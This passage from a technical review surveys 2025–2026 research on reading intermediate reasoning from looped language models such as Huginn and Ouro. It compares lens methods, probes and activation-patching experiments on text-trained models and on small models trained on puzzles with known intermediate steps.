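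A much larger test on a more accurate model gives a better picture of early agreement. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B to choose between listed options without writing any text. It ran the model for eight loops and trained the readout after each one to give the right answer. On 9,645 answerable test questions, 56.7% of the answers never changed after the first loop, and 89.1% never changed after the fourth. Between the first loop and the last, 21.0% of the answers went from wrong to right and 7.3% from right to wrong. Between the fourth loop and the last, these figures were 4.0% and 3.6%, so the later loops kept changing answers but barely improved accuracy.

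In this model, an answer that settles early is much more likely to be right than one that settles late. The last loop's answer was correct for 82.2% of the questions on which the answer never changed, but for only 35.6% of those on which it last changed at loop 8. This is consistent with Huginn's many stable errors, because how far a stable answer can be trusted depends on how often the model is right overall. SanSi answered 72% of all test questions correctly, whereas Huginn, when scored by letter, was right on about a third of the MMLU questions and a fifth of the ARC questions.

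Difficulty probably explains much of the difference between early and late answers. Gan and colleagues measured difficulty by how many of three ordinary models answered each question correctly. Answers settled after 1.4 loops on average for questions that all three solved, compared with 3.0 for questions that only one solved. Early settling may therefore mainly indicate an easy question, and it doesn't reveal errors that the model makes from the start. Among the questions with a single correct option that SanSi got wrong, 60.9% were wrong at every loop.

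The model's confidence helped only a little in finding these errors. From the first loop to the last, the average probability of the chosen option rose from 0.77 to 0.87 when the answer was right and from 0.57 to 0.66 when it was wrong. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose only from 0.760 to 0.795. This is a weakness for any rule that stops the loops once the model is confident.

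### What a normalized readout leaves out

SanSi's early answers were usable partly because Gan and colleagues trained the model's predictions at all eight loops. When they trained only the last loop's prediction, accuracy at the first loop fell from 58.4% to 35.6%. Training every loop's prediction is an obvious way to make a looped model easier to read, but the state may also carry information between loops that doesn't affect those predictions.

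Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, demonstrate this with the scale of the hidden state, meaning the overall size of its numbers. Before the output matrix, many models apply RMSNorm, which divides each token's vector by the root mean square of its entries. The vectors (1, 2, −2) and (10, 20, −20) then give exactly the same prediction. If H is the state and L the prediction loss, it follows that

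L(αH) = L(H) for every α > 0

Scaling the state H up or down doesn't change the loss, so the loss gradient has no component along H, and training on that loop's prediction cannot directly correct the scale of H. Losses at later loops can affect the scale indirectly, but their influence weakens as the state grows.

Scale does affect the next loop. In the models that Sharma and Vu studied, each layer computes its update from a normalized copy of the state and adds it to the original. For a state with scale s and direction v, a loop gives approximately

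F(sv) = sv + b(v)

The update b depends on the state's direction but not on its scale. Any part of b that points along v lengthens the state, and the rest turns it. The same update turns a longer state less. An update of length 1 at right angles to the state turns a state of length 10 by about 6 degrees, but a state of length 1,000 by less than a tenth of a degree.

To test whether the scale grows in training, Sharma and Vu trained looped models with 44 and 129 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, using four loops and no normalization between them. They applied the loss either at the last loop only or at every loop, and decoded the states either with RMSNorm or without it ("raw"). In some runs, they also penalized large states. The table gives the average length of a token's state after the last loop, over three training runs.

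| Loss | Readout | 44M model | 129M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last loop | RMSNorm | 5,674 | 5,997 |
| Last loop | raw | 15 | 24 |
| Every loop | RMSNorm | 39,207 | 56,051 |
| Every loop | raw | 44 | 77 |
| Every loop, with penalty | RMSNorm | 17 | 22 |

With a normalized readout, training every loop did not limit the scale of the states, which ended up even longer than when only the last loop was trained. The averages for that row vary widely between runs, and a small share of tokens with extremely long states raises them, but the contrast with the other rows is far too large for this to explain. The penalty works even with RMSNorm, so the cause is the missing training signal for scale, not normalization itself.

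The long states made the additional loops almost useless. Sharma and Vu measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. In the smaller model trained at every loop with RMSNorm, perplexity was 5.58 after one loop and 5.59 after four. With the penalty, it fell from 5.22 to 5.00. The first and last loops of a model with long states may therefore agree because the later loops can barely change the state's direction, rather than because the first loop has already solved the problem.

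There is little sign that the growing scale held information the model needed. Resetting every token's scale to its value after the first loop raised the loss by no more than 0.0005 in the models with RMSNorm readouts.

Ouro largely avoids the problem because it also applies RMSNorm between loops, which resets the scale each time so that it cannot build up. Sharma and Vu multiplied the final state of the published 1.4B model by factors from 0.1 to 10, and its loss barely changed, so the readout is insensitive to scale in Ouro too.

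## Searching released models for intermediate reasoning steps

To calculate 2*3+1 step by step, a model has to find 6 before it can find 7. If a looped model does this across its loops, an early readout might give "6" and a later one "7", and an observer would learn how the model reached its answer. This counts as step-by-step reasoning only if the 6 becomes readable before the 7 and the later computation depends on the 6. Ouro and Huginn learned from general text, so nothing in their training forces them to keep an intermediate value where a lens can decode it.

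### One-digit arithmetic in Huginn

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched Huginn for such a sequence. They used 2,000 questions that combine two operations on three one-digit numbers, such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?". An instruction and four examples with bare answers kept the model from writing out reasoning. With 16 loops, Huginn answered only 19% of the questions correctly.

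The researchers used both the logit lens and the coda lens to decode the state at the last token of the prompt after every layer. The table shows the five most probable tokens for one question in the last loop.

| Repeated layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| Second | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
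| Third | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| Fourth | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The fourth layer's output decodes to nonsense with the logit lens but to digits with the coda lens. The first two layers give digits only with the logit lens. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern across 100 questions. They suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output has to work as input to both the coda and the first layer of the next loop. Someone who applied only the logit lens to that layer would wrongly conclude that Huginn's state contained no numbers.

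To look for the steps themselves, Lu and colleagues selected 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. They tracked the rank of both results among all vocabulary tokens, using the third layer for the logit lens and the fourth for the coda lens. In a step-by-step calculation, the intermediate result should rise to the top before the final result. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final result generally ranked above the intermediate one. In most examples, though, the two swapped places around loop 6. They speculate that the model may then be revising its answer in light of the intermediate result, but they leave the question to future work.

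This is weak evidence that Huginn lacks intermediate steps, and the paper doesn't claim to rule them out. Sums this small may not need separate steps, because a model can memorize many of them. Huginn's accuracy was 19%, so some of its 67 correct answers may be lucky guesses. Averaging the ranks would hide a 6 that appears briefly at loop 2 in one question and at loop 5 in another. The comparison token was the word "the", so both results may rise only because the model is about to output some digit. Huginn could also hold the intermediate result at an earlier token, such as the closing bracket, where these readouts would miss it. Lu and colleagues did not intervene on the states, and they name activation patching as a next step.

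Huginn may also do little multi-step calculation in its loops. When Lu and colleagues suppressed written reasoning on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, and did not improve further with up to 256 loops. With written reasoning and 64 loops, accuracy was 25% or 38%, depending on how strictly they scored the answer format.

Von Busch (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about Huginn in *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, the write-up of a 30-hour research sprint run by BlueDot Impact. It describes a few examples in which the decoded answer changes from wrong to right. For "732 + 359 =", the coda lens gave "0" as the third digit at loop 22 and "9" from loop 23 onwards. The correct sum is 1091, so the model would have been wrong if it had stopped after 16 loops. On a word problem about a bakery, the same lens returned the word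 "adding".

These examples confirm that Huginn's answer can change late, but they do not show an intermediate step. The tens digits of 732 and 359 sum to 8, or 9 with the carry, so a change from "8" to "9" would have suggested a calculation in progress. The "0" is a wrong digit, and "adding" names the operation without giving a value. With so few examples and no intervention, the project is mainly an independent check that the coda lens works at the end of Huginn's loops.

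### Why neighbouring layers decode so differently

The sharp differences between Huginn's layers fit a result about fixed points from Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. A looped model has reached a fixed point when another loop leaves its state unchanged. For a block with layers B1 to Bk and a state X, this means

Bk(… B2(B1(X)) …) = X

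Now let Y = B1(X) be the state after the first layer. Applying B1 to both sides of the equation gives

B1(Bk(… B2(Y) …)) = Y

So Y also returns to itself after a full cycle, as does the state after each of the remaining layers. But X and Y can be very different vectors. The state after each layer can therefore stop changing from one loop to the next while the state still changes from layer to layer within each loop. Decoding all the layers in order then produces an oscillation that is unrelated to reasoning steps. Seeing what the loops change requires comparing the same layer across loops.

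Blayney and colleagues ran four models for 128 loops and measured how far each loop's state was from the last. Huginn settled and Ouro-1.4B kept drifting, as in the shorter runs by Olszowiec and colleagues. Parcae and a Llama model with an added re-read loop also settled quickly. Without a system prompt, only about 0.02% of tokens in Huginn failed to settle. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) similarly found that updates in a small GPT-2-style model shrank within 5 to 10 loops.

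Blayney and colleagues also measured how widely each layer spreads its attention over the preceding tokens. The pattern repeated in every loop, and in Ouro the pattern within a single loop resembled the pattern across a complete Llama model. One loop of Ouro is therefore closer to a full pass through an ordinary transformer than to one step of a calculation. An intermediate result could appear in the middle layers and disappear before the loop ends, so a direct readout at the end of the loop would miss it.

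The method also affects which layers are most readable. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, the logit lens generally became more accurate towards the end of the loop, while trained probes did best in the middle layers. In Ouro's later loops, the logit lens's accuracy first fell and then recovered. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to Ouro's lack of a coda. Without one, each loop has to end in a state that the output layers can decode, and the first layers of the next loop convert it back into a form suited to further processing. Huginn's probe accuracy rose steeply for about ten loops and then levelled off. This shows that the loops improve the state, but it doesn't show that they carry out separate steps.

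### Fitting a Jacobian lens

Instead of applying the output layers to a state directly, Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, first converted it with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2026 for ordinary transformers. The lens measures how a small change to the state h(v) at one layer would change the state h(t) at a later target layer, and averages this effect over many prompts:

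J(v) = average of ∂h(t) / ∂h(v)

To read a state with the lens, one multiplies h(v) by the matrix J(v) and applies the output layers to the result. Unlike a trained probe, the lens does not need examples labelled with the right answer.

Averaging across prompts limits how far apart the lens's two layers can be. If a small push in some direction moves the target by +2 in each of two prompts, the average is +2 and the lens preserves that direction. If the push moves the target by +2 in one prompt and −2 in the other, the average is zero and the direction disappears from the readout, although it matters in both prompts. The more computation lies between the two layers, the more the effects vary from prompt to prompt and cancel out.

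To fit the lens to looped models, Wang and Reid unrolled the loops, treating each pass through a layer as a separate layer. A layer's passes share the same weights, but each has its own state and its own matrix J. Recording these states requires care because standard software keeps only one per layer and would silently overwrite those from earlier loops. They estimated the matrices from 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each.

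Wang and Reid's first lenses used the last layer as the target, as is usual for ordinary transformers, and worked badly in both models. In Ouro, they produced only punctuation for the first three loops. Wang and Reid then fitted separate lenses to the ends of the loops in both models. In Huginn, the matrices for loops 8 and 12 were almost identical when compared at the same distance from their targets, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991, so a lens for one loop can be used for the others. Ouro's matrices were less alike, with an average similarity of 0.885.

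### Concepts between the question and the answer

Wang and Reid gave Ouro the unfinished sentence "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the middle layers of loop 1, the lens returned words such as "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". From loop 2 onwards it returned "Italy", which is not in the prompt and is not the answer. Italy is the intermediate result needed to find the currency, so this is much closer to a visible reasoning step than anything Lu and colleagues found in Huginn.

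The number of loops Ouro needed depended on the question. For a prompt about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" was the top token by the end of loop 1. For 47 + 38, the middle layers settled on the answer only in loop 4, although the loop-end readout gave "eighty" from loop 2 onward. Wang and Reid interpret "eighty" as a partial answer, but it could also be a rough guess at the total. These are single prompts, so they do not show how often Ouro behaves this way.

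In a more quantitative test, Wang and Reid asked Ouro what currency the boot-shaped country had before 2002. Ouro correctly answered "the Italian lira". They approximated each state as a combination of up to 25 lens directions, each belonging to one token, and counted the layers and positions at which a given token appeared. The count for "Italy" rose from 177 in the first loop to 390 in the last. The count for "euro", a plausible wrong answer, peaked at 259 in loop 2 and fell to 188 by the last loop. These counts include positions in the reply, some of which come after the word "Italian", so they cannot show that Ouro identified the country before it began to answer.

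In Ouro, the lens fails at the boundary between loops. Wang and Reid took a state from the middle of loop 2 that contained "Italy" and used a Jacobian matrix to convert it to the form of loop 3. "Italy" could not be recovered from the result, even though the actual state in loop 3 also contained it. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, the concept survived a conversion across 39 layers that preserved the overall state less well than Ouro's did, so distance alone does not explain the failure. The cause may be that Ouro is trained on every loop's output. Each loop would then translate its content into a form close to output tokens, and the next loop would translate it back in a way that one averaged matrix cannot reproduce.

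Huginn has no such boundary, but its lenses work only within about two loops of their targets. When Wang and Reid used a lens with a nearby target on the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", "Tokyo" became readable by loop 2 or 3 and remained so through all 16 loops. "Tokyo" is the final answer, so the example shows the lens output matching the model's answer early rather than revealing an intermediate step.

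Huginn apparently keeps recalculating its answer from the prompt and retains it for only about two loops, even though "Tokyo" stays readable for much longer. To test whether Huginn stores its answer, Wang and Reid interfered with the prompt embedding, which the model reads again at every loop. When they removed the embedding from loop 8 onwards, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop and then to about 40,000, no better than chance. When they replaced it with the embedding of a different prompt, the model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the replacement began at loop 12. Reading the same token in many consecutive loops therefore does not mean that the model is working through a sequence of steps.

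### Whether the models use the concepts

Wang and Reid also tested whether the decoded concepts affect the answer. While the model was running, they replaced one concept with another along the corresponding lens directions. For example, if a question depended on France and they substituted China, the answer should change to the correct one for China.

In Ouro, keeping the replacement in place throughout loops 2 to 4 worked in 38% of trials, close to the 42% for Qwen3.6-27B. Replacing the concept in only one loop worked less often: 21% of trials for loop 2, 29% for loop 3 and 25% for loop 4. When a replacement in loop 2 failed, the new answer typically reached rank 7 by the end of that loop but fell to rank 44 by loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. The later loops seem to recompute the original concept from the rest of the context.

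The rate in Huginn was only 13%, partly because the model answered 44% of the questions correctly without intervention. A replacement near the last loop worked exactly as well as one spread over three groups of loops, which matches the short reach of the lens.

For Ouro, these experiments show that changing a decodable concept can change the answer in the expected way, but not that the concept comes before the answer. Without intervention, the original answer had a median rank between 1 and 3 at the end of loop 1, and rank 1 by the end of loop 2. If Ouro identifies the concept before the answer on these questions, it probably does much of this within a single loop. The 6-then-7 pattern from one loop to the next remains unconfirmed in both models.

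### Choosing a lens and interpreting a failure

The best lens depends on the model's design and on the layer:

| State | Logit lens | Coda lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, end of a loop | reliable for the next token | same as logit lens | not needed |
| Ouro, inside a loop | poor | same as logit lens | useful with the end of the same loop as target |
| Huginn, first three repeated layers | digits on arithmetic questions | poor in the first two, mixed in the third | useful within about two loops of the target |
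| Huginn, fourth repeated layer | conflicting results | digits on arithmetic questions, except in the earliest loops | useful within about two loops of the target |

Wang and Reid found that, for 64–71% of positions, applying the logit lens to Ouro at the end of a loop gave the token the model went on to write. In the middle of a loop, it did so for only 1–7% of positions.

The conflict over Huginn's fourth layer is harder to resolve. Lu and colleagues got nonsense from this layer with the logit lens. Wang and Reid found that, within each loop, the logit lens gave the next token its highest probability at this layer, though that was only a few percent. Lu and colleagues read a single position before a short arithmetic answer, while Wang and Reid averaged over longer chat replies. That may explain the difference, but neither result can be assumed to hold for other prompts.

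A tuned lens can help to separate an unfamiliar format from missing information. It learns a correction for each layer before applying the output layers:

h → h + W·h + b

The matrix W and the vector b start at zero, so the tuned lens starts out identical to the logit lens. Training then adjusts them so that the decoded probabilities match the model's final ones. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) used both lenses to compare looped models with ordinary ones of the same effective depth. They stopped each model after every layer and used each lens to decode its answers to questions from 19 tasks. If the tuned lens succeeds where the logit lens fails, the information is present in a form that the output layers cannot use directly.

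Kapl and colleagues plotted the results as a measure of how accessible predictions are, and they caution that such readouts do not identify which layers compute those predictions. The tuned lens can also hide the intermediate steps that researchers are looking for. Because it is trained to reproduce the final output, it may turn a state that contains 6 into a prediction of 7. The Jacobian lens does not have this training objective, but it depends on which effects remain after averaging.

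Even a suitable lens can miss information that the model holds. The Jacobian lens measures only influence on the target, so it cannot detect a value that the model has stored but is not currently using. Wang and Reid asked models to keep lists of words in mind and counted how many they could recover with the lens. Reading the lens differently raised the average on the same lists from 2.4 to 4.9 words in Ouro and from 1.8 to 3.6 in Huginn, so these counts reflect what the method can detect more than how much the models remember.

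Interventions can also miss a loop's importance if they remove too little. When Wang and Reid removed a single concept direction from loop 2 of Ouro, all 42 previously correct answers stayed correct, but only 6 did when they removed the ten directions that best described each state.

The spacing of the lenses can create a false trend. With targets at only four of Huginn's 16 loops, concepts seemed to accumulate over successive loops. When Wang and Reid added a lens for every loop, the concept counts stayed nearly level through the middle of the run, so the earlier increase had come from the uneven distances between states and targets.

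Failure to decode a concept is more informative when the same lens finds comparable concepts elsewhere and the model's behaviour is consistent with the concept being absent. When Huginn was asked about the pre-2002 currency, the lens found Italy and related words only five times across all layers, although it could read other concepts, and the model wrongly answered that the currency "was the Euro". Huginn probably never identified the country, though the lens could have missed a trace too weak to affect the answer.

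## Small models trained on tasks with known intermediate steps

When a lens finds no intermediate value in Huginn or Ouro on ordinary text, researchers can't tell whether the lens missed it or the model never computed it. Several groups have therefore trained small looped models on puzzles whose intermediate values are all known in advance. They can then count how often a readout returns the correct value at each step and predict exactly how the answer should change if they alter a step.

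### Following a chain of links

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, used a puzzle about a circle of 16 numbered nodes. The prompt lists the links between the nodes in shuffled order, then gives a starting node and a number of hops. The model has to output the node where the walk ends. If the links include 3→11, 11→6, 6→2 and 2→9, a four-hop walk from node 3 passes through 11, 6 and 2, in that order, and ends at 9. Training never rewarded the model for naming the nodes along the way, but it covered all walks from 1 to 15 hops, so node 11 was the right answer to the one-hop version of the same question.

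The main looped model is a carry loop with four layers that run eight times. For comparison, Sesodia and colleagues trained an ordinary model with 32 separate layers and eight times as many parameters. With the same training settings, the looped model learned the task in all five training runs and the ordinary model in none. At a lower learning rate, the looped model learned it in all five and the ordinary model in four. A fair comparison of their internal steps therefore has to use the lower rate.

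To find the steps, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the node after each hop from the state just before the answer. They counted a node as decodable when its probe's accuracy was at least 0.5 higher than that of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. The table shows the first layer at which each node became decodable on four-hop questions, for three runs of each model at the lower learning rate.

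| Model | Run | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped | 1 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped | 2 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped | 3 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

In the looped model, the nodes became decodable in the right order and a few layers apart, and the answer was decodable with at least two of the eight loops left. In the ordinary model, nearly everything became decodable in the last eight layers, and in one run the answer was decodable a layer before the third node. The ordinary model also produced a gradual sequence, without repeating layers, when the researchers added training on its predictions at layers 8, 16 and 24. In the two of these runs that learned the task, the nodes became decodable from layer 10 or 16 onwards.

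Knowing the true intermediate values can also show which of two correct methods a model uses. On a circle of 16 nodes, twelve hops forward and four hops back end at the same node. In a looped model with two layers and 16 loops, probes recovered all twelve nodes of the forward route almost perfectly but the three intermediate nodes of the backward route only weakly, which indicates that the model was going forward.

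### Steps per loop

The number of steps a looped model performs per loop can vary. Sesodia and colleagues tested this with eight-hop questions and three looped models, all with an effective depth of 32 layers. The model with 16 loops advanced about one hop per loop in two of three runs and finished by loop 12. The model with eight loops needed about two loops for the first hop but later completed two hops within one loop. The model with four loops had to fit several hops into each loop, so a readout taken only at the end of each loop would miss some of the intermediate nodes.

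The number of steps per loop therefore depends on how many loops the model had in training. Sesodia and colleagues point to a similar finding in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026), where looped models solved problems about combining permutations. The models resolved a fixed number of positions per loop, and the training budget determined that number.

The direct readout was much less reliable than the probes. In one run of the eight-loop model, the output layers gave the current node after each loop, with a probability that rose from 0.53 at hop 4 to 1.00 at hop 7. For each loop count, only one run behaved this way. In the other runs, the output layers gave only the final answer, even though the probes could decode the intermediate nodes in most of them. The runs differed only in their random starting weights and training examples, so whether a direct readout shows a model's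 steps depends partly on chance.

### Finishing another run's walk

Even if a node can be decoded, it could be a by-product that the model doesn't use to compute its answer, so Sesodia and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They ran the model on a second prompt, the donor, with the same links but a different starting node. They then copied the donor's states into the original run after a chosen loop and ran the remaining loops. In the example above, the original walk leads from 3 to 9. If the donor's walk leads from 0 to 7 and the model uses the copied states, it should answer 7.

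The copy replaced only part of the model's state, at two token positions: the one just before the answer and the answer's first digit. On six-hop questions, copying after the second loop changed every answer to the donor's in two of the five runs and 97% of answers in a third. Another run reached 100% only when the copy came after the sixth loop. The fifth run had not fully learned the task, and its rate stayed between 46% and 70%. Copying after the second loop is the most informative case because the later loops still have to complete most of the walk from the donor's state.

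A harder version of the test, in which the donor had the same starting node but different links, mostly failed. If the copied state held only the current node, the model should have continued from that node along its own links. It did so in at most 19% of cases in one run, and no more often than chance in the other four. The state evidently carries more than the current node, perhaps something about the links ahead. The experiment shows that the model uses the copied states, but not that it uses the node a probe reads from them.

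Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, got the harder version to work on a different task. Their prompts give a starting entity and a list of relations, each linking any entity to exactly one other. They trained two kinds of three-layer model on up to 11 steps and tested them on longer lists. MR-Loop is a re-read loop that runs once per input token. DR-Loop is a carry loop that runs a random number of times, between two and eight, during training. The two also differ in normalization and in where they produce the answer, so differences between them can't be attributed to any single feature.

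MR-Loop keeps the current entity at the end marker of the prompt. On 14-step lists, the logit lens decoded the right entity there after every loop. Liang and colleagues then replaced the state at the marker with one from another prompt, and the model applied the next relation in the original prompt to the other prompt's entity. On 19-step lists, this replacement worked in 100% of cases at step 5 and 95% at step 14, which is beyond the training length. It may work here because the relations mean the same thing in every prompt, whereas each prompt in the permutation puzzle has its own links.

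DR-Loop instead stores each entity at the position of the relation that produces it. On 14-step lists, inserting a donor's state at position 5 from the third loop onwards made the model give the donor's final answer in 73% of cases. Without intervention, the model answered 86% of these questions correctly.

The most specific patching test comes from models that hold the facts in their weights. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained looped models from scratch to follow chains of these facts. Extra loops let the models answer questions with longer chains than any in training, but too many made their predictions worse, which the researchers call overthinking. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, used probes to read the intermediate entities from the released models. The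 entities became decodable in chain order, although only the last had been a training target.

Massoli and colleagues patched the six-loop version on questions with ten-step chains. At a single token, they replaced only the part of the state that their probes use to distinguish entities (199 of its 768 dimensions) with the donor's. When they did this at the start of any loop from the second to the fifth, the model gave the answer implied by the donor's entity in 79–97% of cases. Changing the same number of random dimensions by the same amount did so in only 10–21%.

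The experiment also used donors that had reached the same entity through different relations. If the model uses the entity itself and not the route to it, the answer should stay the same, and it did in more than 99.5% of cases. This is the strongest evidence so far that a looped model uses a decodable intermediate value, but it comes from only one trained model.

A direct readout of the top token at the answer position would have missed most of these steps. For every loop and version of the model, that token was an entity earlier in the chain than the second-to-last one in at most 6.7% of cases. The probes succeeded partly because they read the relation tokens, where the intermediate entities are stored.

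### Right answers without readable steps

Some models answer correctly even though probes don't find the intermediate steps. In one 16-loop run by Sesodia and colleagues, the model answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly, but the probes never found the nodes reached after hops 2 to 7. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in two other tasks and offer an explanation.

One of the tasks updates a number s by multiplying it by the next input x, adding 1 and keeping the remainder after division by M:

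s(k) = (s(k−1) · x(k) + 1) mod M

With M = 50 and x = 10, the states 3 and 8 both lead to 31. A model that only has to give the final result can therefore ignore the difference between 3 and 8. In general, let G be the combined effect of all the remaining steps. If two states u and v satisfy

G(u) = G(v)

then the model doesn't need to know which of them is correct. If M is prime and no input is a multiple of M, different states never merge, so the model has to preserve every distinction.

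The other task applies a sequence of functions to a small set of states. Some functions are one-to-one, while others can map several states to the same state. The table shows the number of settings in which each model could solve problems longer than those it was trained on.

| Task | Can states merge? | MR-Loop | DR-Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, M not prime | yes | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Arithmetic, M prime | no | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
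| Functions, half of them one-to-one | yes | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Functions, all one-to-one | no | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Entities and relations | no | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

With M = 50, MR-Loop solved the longer problems, but the lens recovered the early states only weakly, and the correct values became clear only near the end. With M = 11, where no states merge, most steps were readable. DR-Loop also answered correctly on a function task with merging states, although many intermediate states remained hard to decode.

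An intermediate value may therefore be missing from the readouts because the model could reach the answer without it. Merging does not explain every case, since some models recovered nearly all the steps on tasks that allow merging, and it does not explain the permutation run, where the links form a single circle and no two nodes merge. Liang and colleagues also looked for the values with the logit lens at the positions where they expected them, so they could have missed values held elsewhere or in another form.

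Conversely, a value can remain decodable when the model can no longer use it. In DR-Loop, Liang and colleagues copied the state for an early entity to the position just before a later relation, then checked whether the model applied that relation to it. The probability of the correct next entity peaked at 0.650 with a newly computed state but at only 0.038 with the state from five loops later, although the lens still identified the copied entity 97% of the time. Adding the average difference between new and old states to the old state restored the peak to 0.698. The state apparently records whether a value is ready for use, which the lens does not show. Liang and colleagues warn that a high lens score is not causal evidence.

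When the steps are readable, they can reveal a failure before the answer appears. On 64 walks of 19 steps, MR-Loop's readout went wrong before the last step in 21, and only one of those 21 ended in the right answer, compared with 41 of the other 43. A monitor could not detect failures this way on an ordinary question, because finding the first wrong step requires knowing the correct ones.

### Training each loop to hold a step

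A developer can also make the steps readable by training for it. In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary language model, into a re-read loop with eight layers each in the prelude, repeated block and coda. One of their tasks describes five boxes with different items and a list of moves that rearrange them, then asks what one of the boxes contains. After loop k, the model's prediction has to match the state of the boxes after k moves. If z(j) is the correct answer after j moves and d is the total number of moves, the training loss is

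L = Σ CE( p(k), z(min(k, d)) )

where p(k) is the prediction after loop k and CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The sum runs over the last loops of each run, at most eight. Wang and colleagues also reset the scale of each state to its value after the first loop, which prevents the growth that Sharma and Vu observed.

Three models trained on questions with at most 16 moves correctly answered 99–100% of questions with 256 moves, where guessing would give 20%. Both parts of the method were necessary. Accuracy at 256 moves fell to 20% without the rescaling and to 21% when every loop had to predict the final answer instead of the current step.

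At the lengths used in training, readable steps are weak evidence of how the model computes, because they show only that training achieved its target. Wang and colleagues applied the step-by-step training to a model that had already learned to solve up to 16 moves in a single pass. The resulting model failed at lengths just beyond those used in training, and they conclude that it had kept its one-pass method. Evidently, the same training target can leave models computing in different ways.

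Success at 256 moves is better evidence because eight repeated layers could hardly work through 200 moves from the prompt within one loop, so loop 200 probably builds on the state from loop 199. This is still an inference from accuracy. Researchers could test it directly by inserting a different arrangement of the boxes after some loop and checking whether the model applies the remaining moves to that arrangement.

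Wang and colleagues suggest that decoding each loop is a way to inspect reasoning the model doesn't write down. Training a model for this doesn't always require labels for each step. If the first few moves of a problem form a shorter problem, the model's own answer to that shorter problem can serve as the target for the corresponding loop. Training with these targets gave 85% accuracy at 256 moves.

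The approach did not extend far when the task was finding connections in a graph. A model can solve this task by exploring many paths at once, so there is no single intermediate answer for each loop. Results on larger models also varied widely between runs. Three runs of the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 81% at 256 moves, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

### The loop at which a stored fact becomes readable

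In another experiment, Massoli and colleagues examined recall of single facts, which involves no chain of steps. They trained looped models with 11 layers and either four or eight loops on invented biographies, each with details such as a person's birth city and employer. Training used only the last loop's predictions. To read the earlier loops, the researchers trained tuned lenses on some of the people and tested them on others whose biographies the model had also learned. They measured the readable information after loop t in bits:

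M(t) = H − CE(t)

H is the uncertainty before reading anything, and CE(t) is the lens's cross-entropy. For 200 equally likely cities, H is log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits. M is zero if the lens does only as well as guessing, and 7.64 if it always gives the right city with certainty. The lenses scored worse than guessing for people the model had never seen, so the lenses were not supplying the facts.

Facts became readable at later loops in models that had learned more biographies. The table shows the average loop at which the readable information reached 95% of its final value.

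| Biographies learned | Model with 4 loops | Model with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.99 | 3.86 |
| 50,000 | 2.98 | 5.53 |
| 100,000 | 3.77 | 6.73 |

The final amount was nearly the same in every case, at about 8.93 bits per fact, so a fact that becomes readable late is not necessarily one the model knows less well. It doesn't necessarily need a long calculation either, since the models with eight loops took almost twice as many loops to recall the same kind of fact. They seem to spread retrieval over the available loops, much as the permutation models did with their hops.

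This delay disappeared when Massoli and colleagues trained the predictions after every loop and gave each loop its own normalization before the output. In all eight configurations, the first loop gave 8.89–8.90 bits, almost as much as the last. The amount of information after the last loop barely changed. Ouro was also trained on every loop's output, which may be one reason its top tokens are usually final after one loop.

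The direct readout was particularly misleading when only the last loop had been trained. After the first loop, it scored between 1 and 94 bits worse than guessing. On the same states, the tuned lenses ranged from slightly worse than guessing to 5.3 bits better.

### What carries over to models trained on text

The warnings about method also apply to larger models. If a small model can hold steps that its output layers don't show, researchers can't assume that a larger model's output layers would show its steps. Sesodia and colleagues apply this point to Huginn, where a search that found no ordered steps used lenses but no trained probes.

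The orderly sequence of steps is much less certain to carry over to models trained on text, such as Huginn. Sesodia and colleagues' models have at most about 26 million parameters, and each ran a fixed number of loops. Their puzzle has one correct node at every step, and training included every shorter walk as a separate question. Text provides neither condition, and the researchers do not claim that the sequence would form without them. Huginn was also trained with a varying number of loops, and the training signal reached only the last eight, so it had less opportunity to learn a fixed schedule.

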